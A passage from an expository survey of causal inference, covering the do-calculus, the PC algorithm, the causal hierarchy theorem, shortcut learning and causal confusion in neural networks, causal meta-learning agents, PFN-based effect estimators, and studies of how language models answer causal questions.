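The inner sum gives the effect of blocking the enzyme. If it were blocked in everyone, 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 82% = 70% would recover, and if it were blocked in no one, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55% would. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 55% = 68.5%, and treating no one gives 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 55% = 56.5%. The drug therefore raises recovery by 12 percentage points, even though treated patients in the records do worse. The calculation uses no measurements of the confounder.

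The calculation fails if the drug also acts by some other route. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models have the same graph and produce the same data, so no statistical method can use the data to tell which model is correct. In the data, Y = 1 in a quarter of the cases with X = 1. But setting X = 1 for everyone makes Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

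In 2006 Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and separately Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, proved that if the three rules cannot remove every do( ), no formula in terms of the observed data exists. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirmed this for the classical problem, where one has data on all the recorded variables together, but showed that the rules can fail when the data come in separate tables. Its example has four recorded variables and one hidden one, with three tables that each cover two variables. The tables fix the joint probabilities of another pair of variables, but no sequence of the rules derives them.

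The do-calculus also applies to transferring findings from one population to another. In Pearl's example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect, and someone wants to know its effect in New York.

- If New Yorkers are older, and age changes the effect, one takes the effect in each age group from Los Angeles and weights it by New York's ages.
- If the cities differ in language skills, which affect neither treatment nor outcome and only reflect age, and the ages are the same, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged.
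- If they differ in a biomarker through which the treatment works, one needs to know how often the biomarker goes with the treatment in New York.

In all three cases the data show that the cities differ in some variable Z, but deciding how to handle that difference requires the graph.

### Recovering part of the graph from data

All these calculations start from a graph. The best-known method for finding one is the PC algorithm, named after the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on the fact that, under its assumptions, two variables have an arrow between them exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*).

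In this example, a bell C rings if at least one of two fair coins, A and B, lands heads. The algorithm receives a long record of all three, but no information about how they work.

1. It links every pair: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. It tests each pair. A and B are independent, so it removes A–B. The bell rings every time A is heads and half the time A is tails, so A–C stays, and B–C stays for the same reason.
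3. It tests the remaining links given the third variable. Among throws where B is tails, the bell rings only if A is heads, so A–C stays. By the same reasoning B–C stays.
4. It looks for colliders. A and B both have a link to C but not to each other, and they became independent without holding C fixed. If C were a cause of either coin, or a step between them, they would have been dependent. So the arrows must be A → C ← B.

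The algorithm has recovered the whole graph from observational data alone. With more variables, it tests increasingly large sets, then orients further links where the opposite direction would create a collider that the tests ruled out.

PC cannot tell a chain from a fork. In the chain A → B → C, A affects C through B. In the fork A ← B → C, B affects both and A has no effect on C. In either case A and C are dependent, but become independent once B is known. PC therefore removes the edge between A and C and stops at A – B – C, without arrowheads. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show that better tests would not help. The chain assigns each outcome the probability P(a) P(b|a) P(c|b), and the fork assigns it P(b) P(a|b) P(c|b). By Bayes' law P(a) P(b|a) and P(b) P(a|b) both equal P(a, b), so either graph can produce any data the other can. The same is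 true of the reversed chain A ← B ← C.

Verma and Pearl proved that any two graphs are equivalent in this sense if and only if they have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked causes. PC outputs one such equivalence class. In the thousand hospital records, severity, treatment and recovery are all dependent on one another, so PC would return a triangle with no arrowheads, which leaves six possible graphs. Corr2Cause, a later test for language models, is built on the same procedure.

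An experiment can distinguish the chain from the fork, because setting A changes C only in the chain. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) explains why by treating the decision to intervene on a variable as another cause of that variable. If the variable already has a cause, it becomes a collider between that cause and the decision, which is the kind of structure PC can detect.

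PC's guarantees assume that there are no hidden common causes, though a successor called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for them but gives a less definite answer. They also assume that the tests give correct results, and in general PC has no bound on its errors for a sample of a given size. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning*, a review of methods for biomedicine, adds that the result can depend on the order in which the variables are listed, a problem that a later version called PC-stable fixes.

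The remaining assumption, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from numbers that happen to cancel. If the bell instead rings when the two coins match, each coin on its own is independent of the bell. PC would then remove all three links, leaving a graph in which nothing affects anything. Such exact cancellations are rare among randomly chosen numbers, but people design machines to produce them, such as thermostats that keep a room at a steady temperature.

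With stronger assumptions, a program can determine the direction of more arrows. Glymour and colleagues describe methods that treat an effect as a function of its cause plus independent noise. For suitable functions or noise, the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause only if the assumed direction is correct. If the assumption about the function and noise is true, a program can therefore orient the arrow between even a single pair of variables.

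### The causal hierarchy theorem

The chain and the fork are a small case of a general result that Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in 2020. The result places no restrictions on a causal model's graph or functions. For almost any causal model, there is another that agrees with it on every question at one level and disagrees on some question at the next. Here "almost any" means that, in a suitable encoding, the models without such a counterpart form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

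Two coins can illustrate the step from association to intervention. In the first model, X is a fair coin, and Y copies it 90% of the time and shows the opposite otherwise. In the second, Y is the fair coin and X copies it in the same way. In either model, the coins both show 1 in 45% of cases, both show 0 in 45%, and show each of the two possible mismatches in 5%. In the third model in the table, a hidden cause picks one of these four combinations with the same frequencies, and neither coin affects the other.

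| Model | Y = 1 when one sees X = 1 | Y = 1 when one sets X = 1 | X = 1 when one sets Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X copies Y | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden cause fixes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even a billion observations would not rule out any of the three models, but a hundred trials with each coin set by hand would almost certainly single out one of them. This gap between the first two levels exists for every model, which *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sums up as "correlation never implies causation absent assumptions". The proof uses the construction in the last row. If the variables in a model depend on one another, one can build a rival in which a single hidden cause produces all the same observations and no variable affects any other. If the variables are all independent, one can build a rival with an effect that does not show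 in the data.

There are exceptions at the next level, that of counterfactuals. If Y always copies X exactly, experiments can answer every counterfactual question too, because no randomness remains for rival models to explain differently.

The theorem concerns what the data determine on their own, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible. In the enzyme example, adding a graph made it possible to answer a question about an intervention from observations. PC worked out the causal structure of the coins and the bell by assuming faithfulness and no hidden causes.

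### Pearl's argument against pattern learning

Pearl had already drawn the conclusion for machine learning in 2018, in *The Book of Why* and in a paper. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) argues that nearly all learning systems of the time were purely statistical, could not reason about actions or about what might have been, and so could not become the basis of human-level AI. Pearl compares them to Babylonian astronomers, who predicted the sky better than their Greek rivals. The Greeks had strange models of the sky, including tubes of fire and a hemispherical earth on the backs of turtles, but this kind of modelling led Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the earth.

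The argument has two premises:

- The training data are purely observational. Nobody set any of the variables from outside, or the data do not show that anybody did.
- The learner has no causal assumptions built in, such as a known arrow, an order in time or a rule about noise.

If both hold, some other causal model fits the data equally well and gives different answers about actions. The learner may still answer correctly, for instance if it treats every association as an effect and there happen to be no confounders, but nothing in its data supports the answer. In *Judea Pearl* (2018), an interview in Amstat News, Pearl said that no causal conclusion is ever possible without causal assumptions or experiments, which he presented as a stronger form of the old warning about correlation.

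That much is hard to dispute. How far it reaches depends on the training data.

| Training data | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|
| Hospital or sales records | Yes, both premises hold |
| The same records with a causal graph, or with dates and the rule that causes come first | Not in full, because the learner has causal assumptions |
| Randomised trials, marked as such | No, for the treatments that the trials compared |
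| A program's record of its own actions and their results | No, for the actions it has tried |
| Text by people who have acted, experimented and explained | Not directly, because the text reports both interventions and causal assumptions |

Pearl accepted several of these exceptions from the start. He wrote that trials supply knowledge of interventions, that children get it by playing with things and that planning programs get it by acting. In the January 2018 paper, he nevertheless listed seven tasks as beyond the reach of "current machine learning systems", although some of those systems already learned from their own actions. In a version for the Association for Computing Machinery, Pearl (2018) wrote "associational learning systems" instead. The mathematics supports only this narrower claim. Pearl revised his view of language models in 2023.

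If a system violates a premise of the proof that it must fail, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still fail. Pearl's complaint was partly about interventions that a system has never encountered, such as a ban on cigarettes. A program that has pressed each of ten switches separately has no experimental data on the 45 possible pairs, and predicting what a pair will do requires some idea of how the switches combine. The gap between known and new interventions is wider for models that learn from text. A model may have been trained on a report that a drug failed in a trial and still be unable to work out what would happen if a hospital changed how it uses that drug.

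Passing Pearl and Mackenzie's mini-Turing test would not show that a system can learn causes from data. A hand-written causal model is enough to pass on the firing squad story, because a person has already supplied the causal structure that the PC algorithm tries to infer from data.

### Sound inference over chosen variables

The graph methods are an advance on hand-written rules. A rule program with a missing rule gave a wrong answer, whereas the do-calculus can show that the assumptions and the data do not settle a question. The graph methods also make their assumptions explicit. In the enzyme example, a critic can challenge the claims that the drug acts only through the enzyme and that severity does not affect the enzyme. Pearl told Amstat News that this openness, along with being able to test some assumptions against data, makes observational studies serious competitors to randomised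 trials.

Some assumptions still cannot be tested, as with the two graphs that fitted the same hospital records equally well. A review on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), agrees with the book that qualitative and quantitative modelling are separate jobs, but points out that the book's arrows show only whether one thing affects another and leave the size of the effect to statistics. Estimating that size can easily be the harder job when deciding on a drug's dose.

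These methods do not choose the variables. If the hospital's column "treated" covers two drugs, one that helps and one that harms, setting "treated" to yes has no single effect, because the result depends on which drug the patient gets. The do-calculus would still return a formula and PC would still return a graph, but neither result would show that the column needs splitting. FCI can sometimes detect that two variables share a hidden cause, but it cannot identify that cause as severity or show how to measure it. Glymour and colleagues report that PC can handle tens of thousands of variables if each has few direct links, but a photograph has more pixels than that, and no pixel is a plausible cause of anything a person would ask about. By the standard of general causal reasoning, these are narrow tools that are reliable when their assumptions hold and depend on a person to list the variables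 that might matter.

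## Neural networks that learned shortcuts and agents that learned by acting, from 2015

In the mid-1990s, a large healthcare project trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on real patients. A program that learned readable rules had learned from the records that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned this too.

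Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of asthma patients get intensive care and 5% of those die, while 30% of those who don't get it die. Then 7.5% of asthma patients die overall, compared with 11% of other patients. If a hospital used these overall rates to choose whom to send home, it would start with the asthma patients, and 30% of those it sent home would die.

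Asthma is a confounder here because it affects both the care patients get and their chance of dying. The records had 46 columns, but none for intensive care. A model that learns from them can correctly predict deaths under the hospitals' usual practice, but the decision about care depends on what would happen if that practice changed. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that such a model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

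The 2015 model adds up a separate curve for each column of the data, plus a few for pairs of columns, so that doctors can read and edit it. It learned the asthma pattern again from the records of 9,847 patients, and also rated people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk, probably for similar reasons. It was slightly more accurate overall than less readable methods, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to notice the odd curves and know enough medicine to correct them.

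Image classifiers can pick up confounded patterns too. A network that learns to recognise cows from photographs of farms may rely on the grass. The location of a photograph affects both which animals are in it and what is behind them, so it is a confounder. Selection can strengthen the link between animal and background. If people keep a picture because it shows a typical cow in a typical field, the animal and the background both affect whether the picture enters the collection, which makes entry a collider. Test pictures from the same collection share the pattern, so a network that relies on grass can score well on them but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

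According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), neural networks tend to learn the easiest features that give correct classifications, and may use an image's background or texture instead of the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) examined such failures across several fields of deep learning.

### More information, worse driving

Shortcuts can do more damage when a program's own actions determine what it sees next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts a while, the light predicts very well whether the driver will be braking at the next moment. But a network that brakes only when the light is on will never start to brake, because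 the light is an effect of braking. With the dashboard covered, the network would have to learn when to brake from things on the road, such as pedestrians. The confounder is what happened at the previous moment, which affects both what the camera shows now and what the driver does now.

The brake light is a made-up example, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in five standard tasks, including the video game Pong. They gave one imitator the usual input and another the same input plus the demonstrator's previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The Pong imitator with the number predicted the demonstrator's moves better but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving simulation by Dequan Wang and colleagues, in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but drove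 about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then try different subsets in the environment and see which earn the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trials. In Pong, it raised the score to that of a comparable imitator whose input lacked the number. The PC algorithm could not have done this from the recordings, because they violate its faithfulness assumption.

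The remedy requires trial runs, which are dangerous in a real car. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids them by assuming that the previous action is the misleading input. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead vary a task's starting state, and prove that under certain assumptions their method never discards a true cause. They tested it on two simple control systems.

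### Looking for what stays the same

A more general remedy uses data from several environments. The relation between an effect and its direct causes should stay the same from one to the next, while shortcuts often change. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into invariant risk minimisation in 2019. The network first computes features Φ(x) from its input, and a final step w turns them into a prediction. Training solves

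minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. In other words, the features must be ones for which the same final step is the best choice everywhere.

The best-known test of invariant risk minimisation uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits and asks whether the digit is low or high. The digit's shape matches the recorded answer 75% of the time. Its colour matches 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and got 17% right in the test. One trained with invariant risk minimisation got 67%, not far below the 75% possible from shape alone.

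The method performed much worse elsewhere. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind on seven collections of images and found that ordinary training, if carefully tuned, did about as well as any of them. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimisation can fail unless there are more environments than shortcut features. The method also would not correct the error in the pneumonia records if every hospital sent asthma patients to intensive care, because the link between asthma and survival would be the same in all of them.

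Causal representation learning is more ambitious because it tries to recover the variables themselves, such as the position of a ball, from raw data such as pixels. This is difficult because many sets of variables can describe the same data. For example, if two hidden quantities are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent, and no one can tell from observations alone which pair is real. Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that interventions can resolve this ambiguity in linear models. One intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover them all, and leaving one out can make recovery impossible.

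The choice of variables also matters in practice. When de Haan and colleagues used a fixed rotation to mix the inputs of one task, so that each number combined every variable, their search for the true causes earned less reward. For the video games, they used a network to separate the image into 30 or 50 numbers before searching. This partly addresses the problem that no single pixel causes anything of interest, but the games had only a few moving objects.

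### Agents in many small worlds

A network trained in only one world can exploit any regularity of that world. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, instead gave their agent a new causal model in every episode. Each model had five variables, one of them hidden, and every variable included a little random noise. Each possible arrow between variables had a strength of −1, 0 or 1, which allows 59,049 graphs. The researchers reserved 408 of these for testing and excluded their equivalents from training.

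An episode lasted five steps. In each of the first four, the agent picked a variable, and the environment set it to 5 and showed the resulting values. At the last step, the environment set a random variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would then be highest. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. Correlation can mislead the agent at this step because, if A raises B, A is usually low when B happens to be low, but setting B to −5 leaves A near zero. The network's weights were fixed during testing, so it could keep what it learned about a new graph only in its short-term memory.

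The researchers also trained agents that could only observe, not intervene. These agents could ask to see a case in which a chosen variable happened to equal 5. In a third version, the last step reused the noise from the previous step, so the agent had to work out what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention.

| Agent | Compared with | Result | Where the advantage appeared |
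|---|---|---|---|
| Observes chosen cases | The best possible strategy using correlations alone | Higher reward (p = 0.00006) | Only when the variable set at the last step had a cause |
| Intervenes | The agent that observes chosen cases | Slightly higher reward overall (p = 0.06) | When a hidden confounder affected that variable (p = 0.00001) |
| Intervenes, with the noise repeated | The agent that intervenes, with fresh noise | Higher reward (p = 0.00002) | Only when several variables would otherwise tie for highest |

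The last column is the strongest evidence, because each advantage appeared only where the theory of causal models predicts it. Agents that chose their own interventions also did better than agents that intervened at random, so they had learned something about which experiments are useful.

The first row is consistent with the proof that observations alone underdetermine causes, because the training worlds had causal assumptions built in. Arrows always ran from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, so an agent that received the variables in that order could learn in advance which way any arrow must point. All the noise was also the same size. The agent had learned to reason within a family of causal models that its designers had chosen.

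### Learning to experiment from recordings

An agent can learn such a strategy without acting during training. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate recordings of an expert program. In each recording, the expert faced a new causal model with five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and chose the best intervention to achieve it.

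In the training recordings, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through other variables. In the test, D was the main influence on E. A network that only imitated the recordings would never have used D to raise E. The trained agent ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether a simpler strategy could explain the result. One strategy repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another chose the intervention that had changed the goal variable most, reversing its sign if necessary. Two more used only correlations. The agent's choices matched the optimal strategy significantly better than any of these. In a version with ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered, the agent learned to experiment on exactly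 those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

This imitator succeeded where the driving imitator failed partly because its recordings contained deliberate experiments on a different causal model each time, so no fixed shortcut would have predicted the expert's final choices well. The result also supports the exception to Pearl's argument that covers records of other people's experiments. But the agent still had to intervene during the test, because it could not learn a new system's structure just by watching.

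Explanations made a large difference in a harder task, where the agent saw coloured shapes and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in all three, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which one mattered. Agents that also learned to predict sentences about shape, such as "this object is uniquely square", later chose by shape, and those that predicted sentences about texture chose by texture.

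The researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. After four examples in which two of the properties mattered, the model could experiment in a new case and discover that the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two properties, so the result shows only what the model could do with a good prompt. All the tasks also came with a short list of possible experiments.

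### Networks that estimate effects from a table

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same approach to the practical problem of estimating a treatment's effect from ordinary records. They build on TabPFN, a network trained on millions of simulated tables to fill in a missing column of a table. Given a whole new table, it makes its predictions at once, without any change to its weights. Such a network approximates Bayesian inference, with the simulated tables serving as the prior beliefs.

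Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, generate each training example as follows.

1. Take a table, either a real one from a library of 337 or a simulated one, and choose some columns as the characteristics of each case.
2. Choose two more columns and relabel them as the expected outcomes without and with treatment.
3. Make each case's chance of treatment a random function of its characteristics, and draw the treatment accordingly.
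4. Show the network only the outcome under the treatment drawn, sometimes with added noise, and train it to predict the expected outcome under either treatment.

Step 3 contains the main causal assumption. Treatment depends only on columns that the network can see, so no training example has a hidden confounder. Every case also has some chance of getting either treatment. In the hospital example with severe and mild cases, a well-trained network should find the true benefit of 15 percentage points if the records include severity. If they don't, the network has no way to detect the problem and will probably report that the drug harms patients. If the extra column instead records a complication of the treatment, the correct answer is a harm of 12 points, but the network will probably still report a benefit of 15, because every such column in its training came before the treatment.

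CausalPFN ranked first on average across 310 standard test datasets for estimating how effects vary between individuals, ahead of methods that fit each dataset separately. These tests also assume that the recorded columns are enough to adjust for confounding. When Balazadeh and colleagues trained a version on one family of mathematical functions and tested it on another, it became severely overconfident. An adjustment that uses only the observed data fixed this in their tests.

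*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. Its simulator draws a random causal model, including its graph, and generates a table of observations. It then intervenes to set the treatment to 0 or 1 and generates new outcomes. The network learns to predict the outcomes of these interventions from the observations, without ever receiving the graph.

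The tests of Do-PFN covered six kinds of graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. Do-PFN did about as well as methods that had the correct graph. It also clearly beat a network trained on the same simulated worlds to predict ordinary observations, so the training on interventions made the difference. In one of the six graphs, a hidden confounder makes the effect impossible to identify, and there Do-PFN appropriately gave a wide range of answers. When several causal models fit a table equally well, it can at best weight them by how often its simulator produces each, so the accuracy of its answer depends on how closely the simulator matches the world. There was little evidence on that match, since even the two tests with real data took their correct answers from a model fitted to an agreed graph.

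Later comparisons were less favourable. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 causal models and gave each method the same cases in four different tables. The tables included, respectively, the confounder, a mediator, two noisy measurements of the confounder, and an instrument, which is a variable, such as a random offer of treatment, that affects the outcome only through the treatment. They also tested CausalFM, a similar network whose training covers confounders, mediators and instruments. CausalFM was the most accurate with the instrument. With the other three tables, the most accurate method was a recent version of TabPFN, which has no causal training, combined with the standard formula for that situation.

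When Jung and colleagues then reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome in the simulated models, CausalPFN's estimates changed substantially, although the treatment's effect had not. They also doubled the mediator's influence, which doubles the effect, but Do-PFN's estimates did not change accordingly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two networks, which received the instrument and the noisy measurements as ordinary columns with no indication of their role. But on a standard benchmark where the confounders are ordinary columns, TabPFN with a suitable procedure had a mean squared error of 1.1, against 3.2 for CausalPFN and 31.5 for Do-PFN. CausalPFN performed best on one of the two sets of job-training data.

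*MapPFN* (2026) uses these networks to predict how cells respond when an experimenter alters their genes, in biological settings new to the network. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) notes that existing guarantees show at best that the networks' estimates approach the right answer as the data grow, without describing how they approach it.

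The formulas that made TabPFN competitive require a person to decide which column is the confounder, the mediator or the instrument. Do-PFN does not require that decision, but its user still has to pick the columns and mark one as the treatment.

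## Language models that answer causal questions from text, 2020 to 2026

CausalPFN and Do-PFN work on columns of numbers, with no information about what the columns stand for. A language model given only the names "severity", "treatment" and "recovery", with no patient records, can reply that severity affects who gets treated. Causal graph methods always needed a person to supply this kind of knowledge, so a program that supplies it is useful wherever the knowledge comes from. Researchers disagree about where the model's answers come from, which matters because the source affects whether the answers will be right about causes nobody has written about.

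### Tests of everyday causal knowledge

In 2011, Melissa Roemmele and colleagues published COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a set of 1,000 questions. Each question describes an event in one sentence and gives two possible causes or two possible effects. In one example, a smoke alarm went off, and the speaker had either lit a candle or burnt dinner (reproduced in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, 2025). Either could set off an alarm, but burnt dinner is the more likely cause. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 92% of COPA correctly after reading a few dozen solved examples. Chi, Li and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), and it got 99%.

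Picking the more likely of two candidates is easier than deciding whether there is a causal link at all. *ACCESS* (2025) mixes 1,494 cause-and-effect pairs of everyday events with 1,000 random pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an F1 score of only 0.56 out of 1 on these pairs. F1 combines the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links the model found.

The Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection from statistics that Joris Mooij and colleagues described in 2016, consist of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, each with a table of measurements. The original task was to tell cause from effect using the measurements, as methods based on leftover noise do. *LMPriors* (2022) added a language model, which read a description of the two variables and gave a probability for each direction. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities was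 then added to the score from a statistical method. If the statistical method favours one direction by a factor of 2 and the language model favours the other by a factor of 20, the combined score favours the language model's direction by a factor of 10.

### GPT-4 without the data

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan gave GPT-4 the names of the two variables in each Tübingen pair, without any numbers, and asked which was more likely to cause the other. It chose the right direction for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. On CRASS, a set of multiple-choice questions about how short everyday situations would have turned out if something had been different, GPT-4 scored 92%, 20 points above the previous best. It also judged, with 86% accuracy, whether an event in a short story was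 a necessary cause of the outcome (the outcome would not have happened without it) or a sufficient one (enough by itself). In the firing squad, soldier A's shot is sufficient for the prisoner's death but not necessary.

Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs by showing it part of each row of the dataset file and asking for the rest. The model correctly filled in about 60% of the missing cells and about a quarter of the rows, so the file was almost certainly in its training data. They still argued that memorisation could not explain all their results, because the models also did well on test sets created after their training data ended.

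The comparison with earlier methods is not quite fair to either side, because the statistical methods were given unnamed measurements and GPT-4 was given only the variables' names. The ranking can reverse when the answer has to come from numbers. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test on simulated data in which a statistical method called LiNGAM consistently found the right causal direction. Language models did worse, even with simplified instructions for carrying out LiNGAM. Those models are now old, and a current one could write and run the LiNGAM program itself.

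Sharma later co-wrote a paper that is more cautious about such scores, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025). It tests how much models such as GPT-4 have memorised of the standard causal graphs that researchers use to compare methods, many of which date from the 1990s. Given only the name of the Alarm graph, GPT-4 listed all its variables, which it could not have worked out from the name. Given the variables of three small graphs, Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, it also reproduced every arrow. On the much larger Alarm graph, its F1 score for the arrows was only 0.49, so it had memorised the variables much better than the structure.

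Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had published too recently for the models to have seen. Given the name and variables of any of these graphs, the model recovered none of the arrows. A method that builds a graph by querying a language model step by step did better on one of them, a graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. Its F1 score was 0.54, compared with 0.93 on Asia. Part of the gap may reflect disagreement among the experts, since the Alzheimer's graph includes an arrow if at least two of five experts drew it. Starting the PC algorithm, which also used data, from the language model's graph raised the score to 0.67.

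The score of 0.54 cannot come from a stored copy of the graph, but the model's training text may well have included the fact that brains shrink with age. *DMCD* (2026) found something similar with a system that drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables and then corrects it with data. On a well-known simulation of a chemical plant, tests found no sign that the language model had memorised the published graph, and its performance depended on the descriptions, which a chemical engineer would also need.

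### Causal parrots

The main opposing account is that language models repeat causal facts without being able to reason about causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a learner can get the same causal fact from measurements or from text. For example, it can infer that altitude affects temperature from measurements taken in many places, given suitable assumptions, or read it in Wikipedia. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that measurements alone, without such assumptions, would not be enough. But a program that only observes text can still find the answer, because the Wikipedia sentence states it.

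They formalise this with what they call a meta causal model. Let M₁ be a causal model of some part of the world. A second model, M₂, is "meta" with respect to M₁ if the observations M₂ generates are enough to answer intervention questions about M₁.

One example is the finding that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified model, M₁, three background factors, E₁, E₂ and E₃, are fair coin flips, and E₃ represents wealth. Chocolate consumption is high (X = 1) if E₁ and E₃ are both heads, and there are many laureates (Y = 1) if E₂ and E₃ are both heads. So a quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of those with high chocolate consumption do. Forcing a country to eat more chocolate would leave its probability of having many laureates at a quarter.

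M₂ has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of M₁. The graph has arrows from wealth to chocolate and to laureates, but none from chocolate to laureates, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1) = 1/4. Observing W is therefore enough to answer a question about an intervention.

Many people have written down facts about causes, so questions about causes tend to appear near their correct answers in real text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimises its training error. On this view, the model has learned correlations between statements about causes, and is right about causes as often as its sources are.

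In the example, W contains a graph but not the number 1/4. Someone has to infer from the missing arrow that the intervention changes nothing, and the conjecture leaves out this step. A system that could do this for any graph it read would be reasoning about causes, even if it had learned every graph from a book. The conjecture is therefore plausible for facts that appear in the text, but much less plausible for conclusions that someone has to derive from them.

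Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta model behind the training data and showing that the stored facts are the answers that best reduce the training error. Both are close to impossible, so their experiments test only how well language models answer causal questions. They asked the models whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten letters, sometimes in scrambled order. Other questions used short chains of words, some of them invented ("Quab", "Blaong"), or concerned everyday physics, such as what we can infer about a table if a ball rolls off it. The results table gives the share of right answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

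| Questions | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of letters (20) | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Chains of words (15) | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |
| Everyday physics (36) | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |

On the chains of letters, the three older models did worse than the 75% they would have scored by always answering yes. GPT-4's training data may have included the letter and physics questions, since an earlier version of the paper was already public.

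In another experiment, Zečević and colleagues asked language models about every pair of variables in six small graphs, using five wordings. GPT-3's average F1 scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, and its graphs changed noticeably with the wording. GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on five of the graphs. On the sixth, it often sensibly replied that it could not know whether a particular John or Mary would telephone after an earthquake.

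These scores understate the models' causal knowledge because some true answers are marked wrong. In the Cancer graph, pollution and smoking cause cancer, which affects an X-ray result and breathlessness. Smoking causes breathlessness only through cancer, so the graph has no arrow between them and a truthful "yes" counts as an error. Someone who knew the graph perfectly and truthfully answered "Does X cause Y?" for every pair would say yes eight times and be marked wrong on four of them, for an F1 score of 0.67, compared with GPT-4's average of 0.51.

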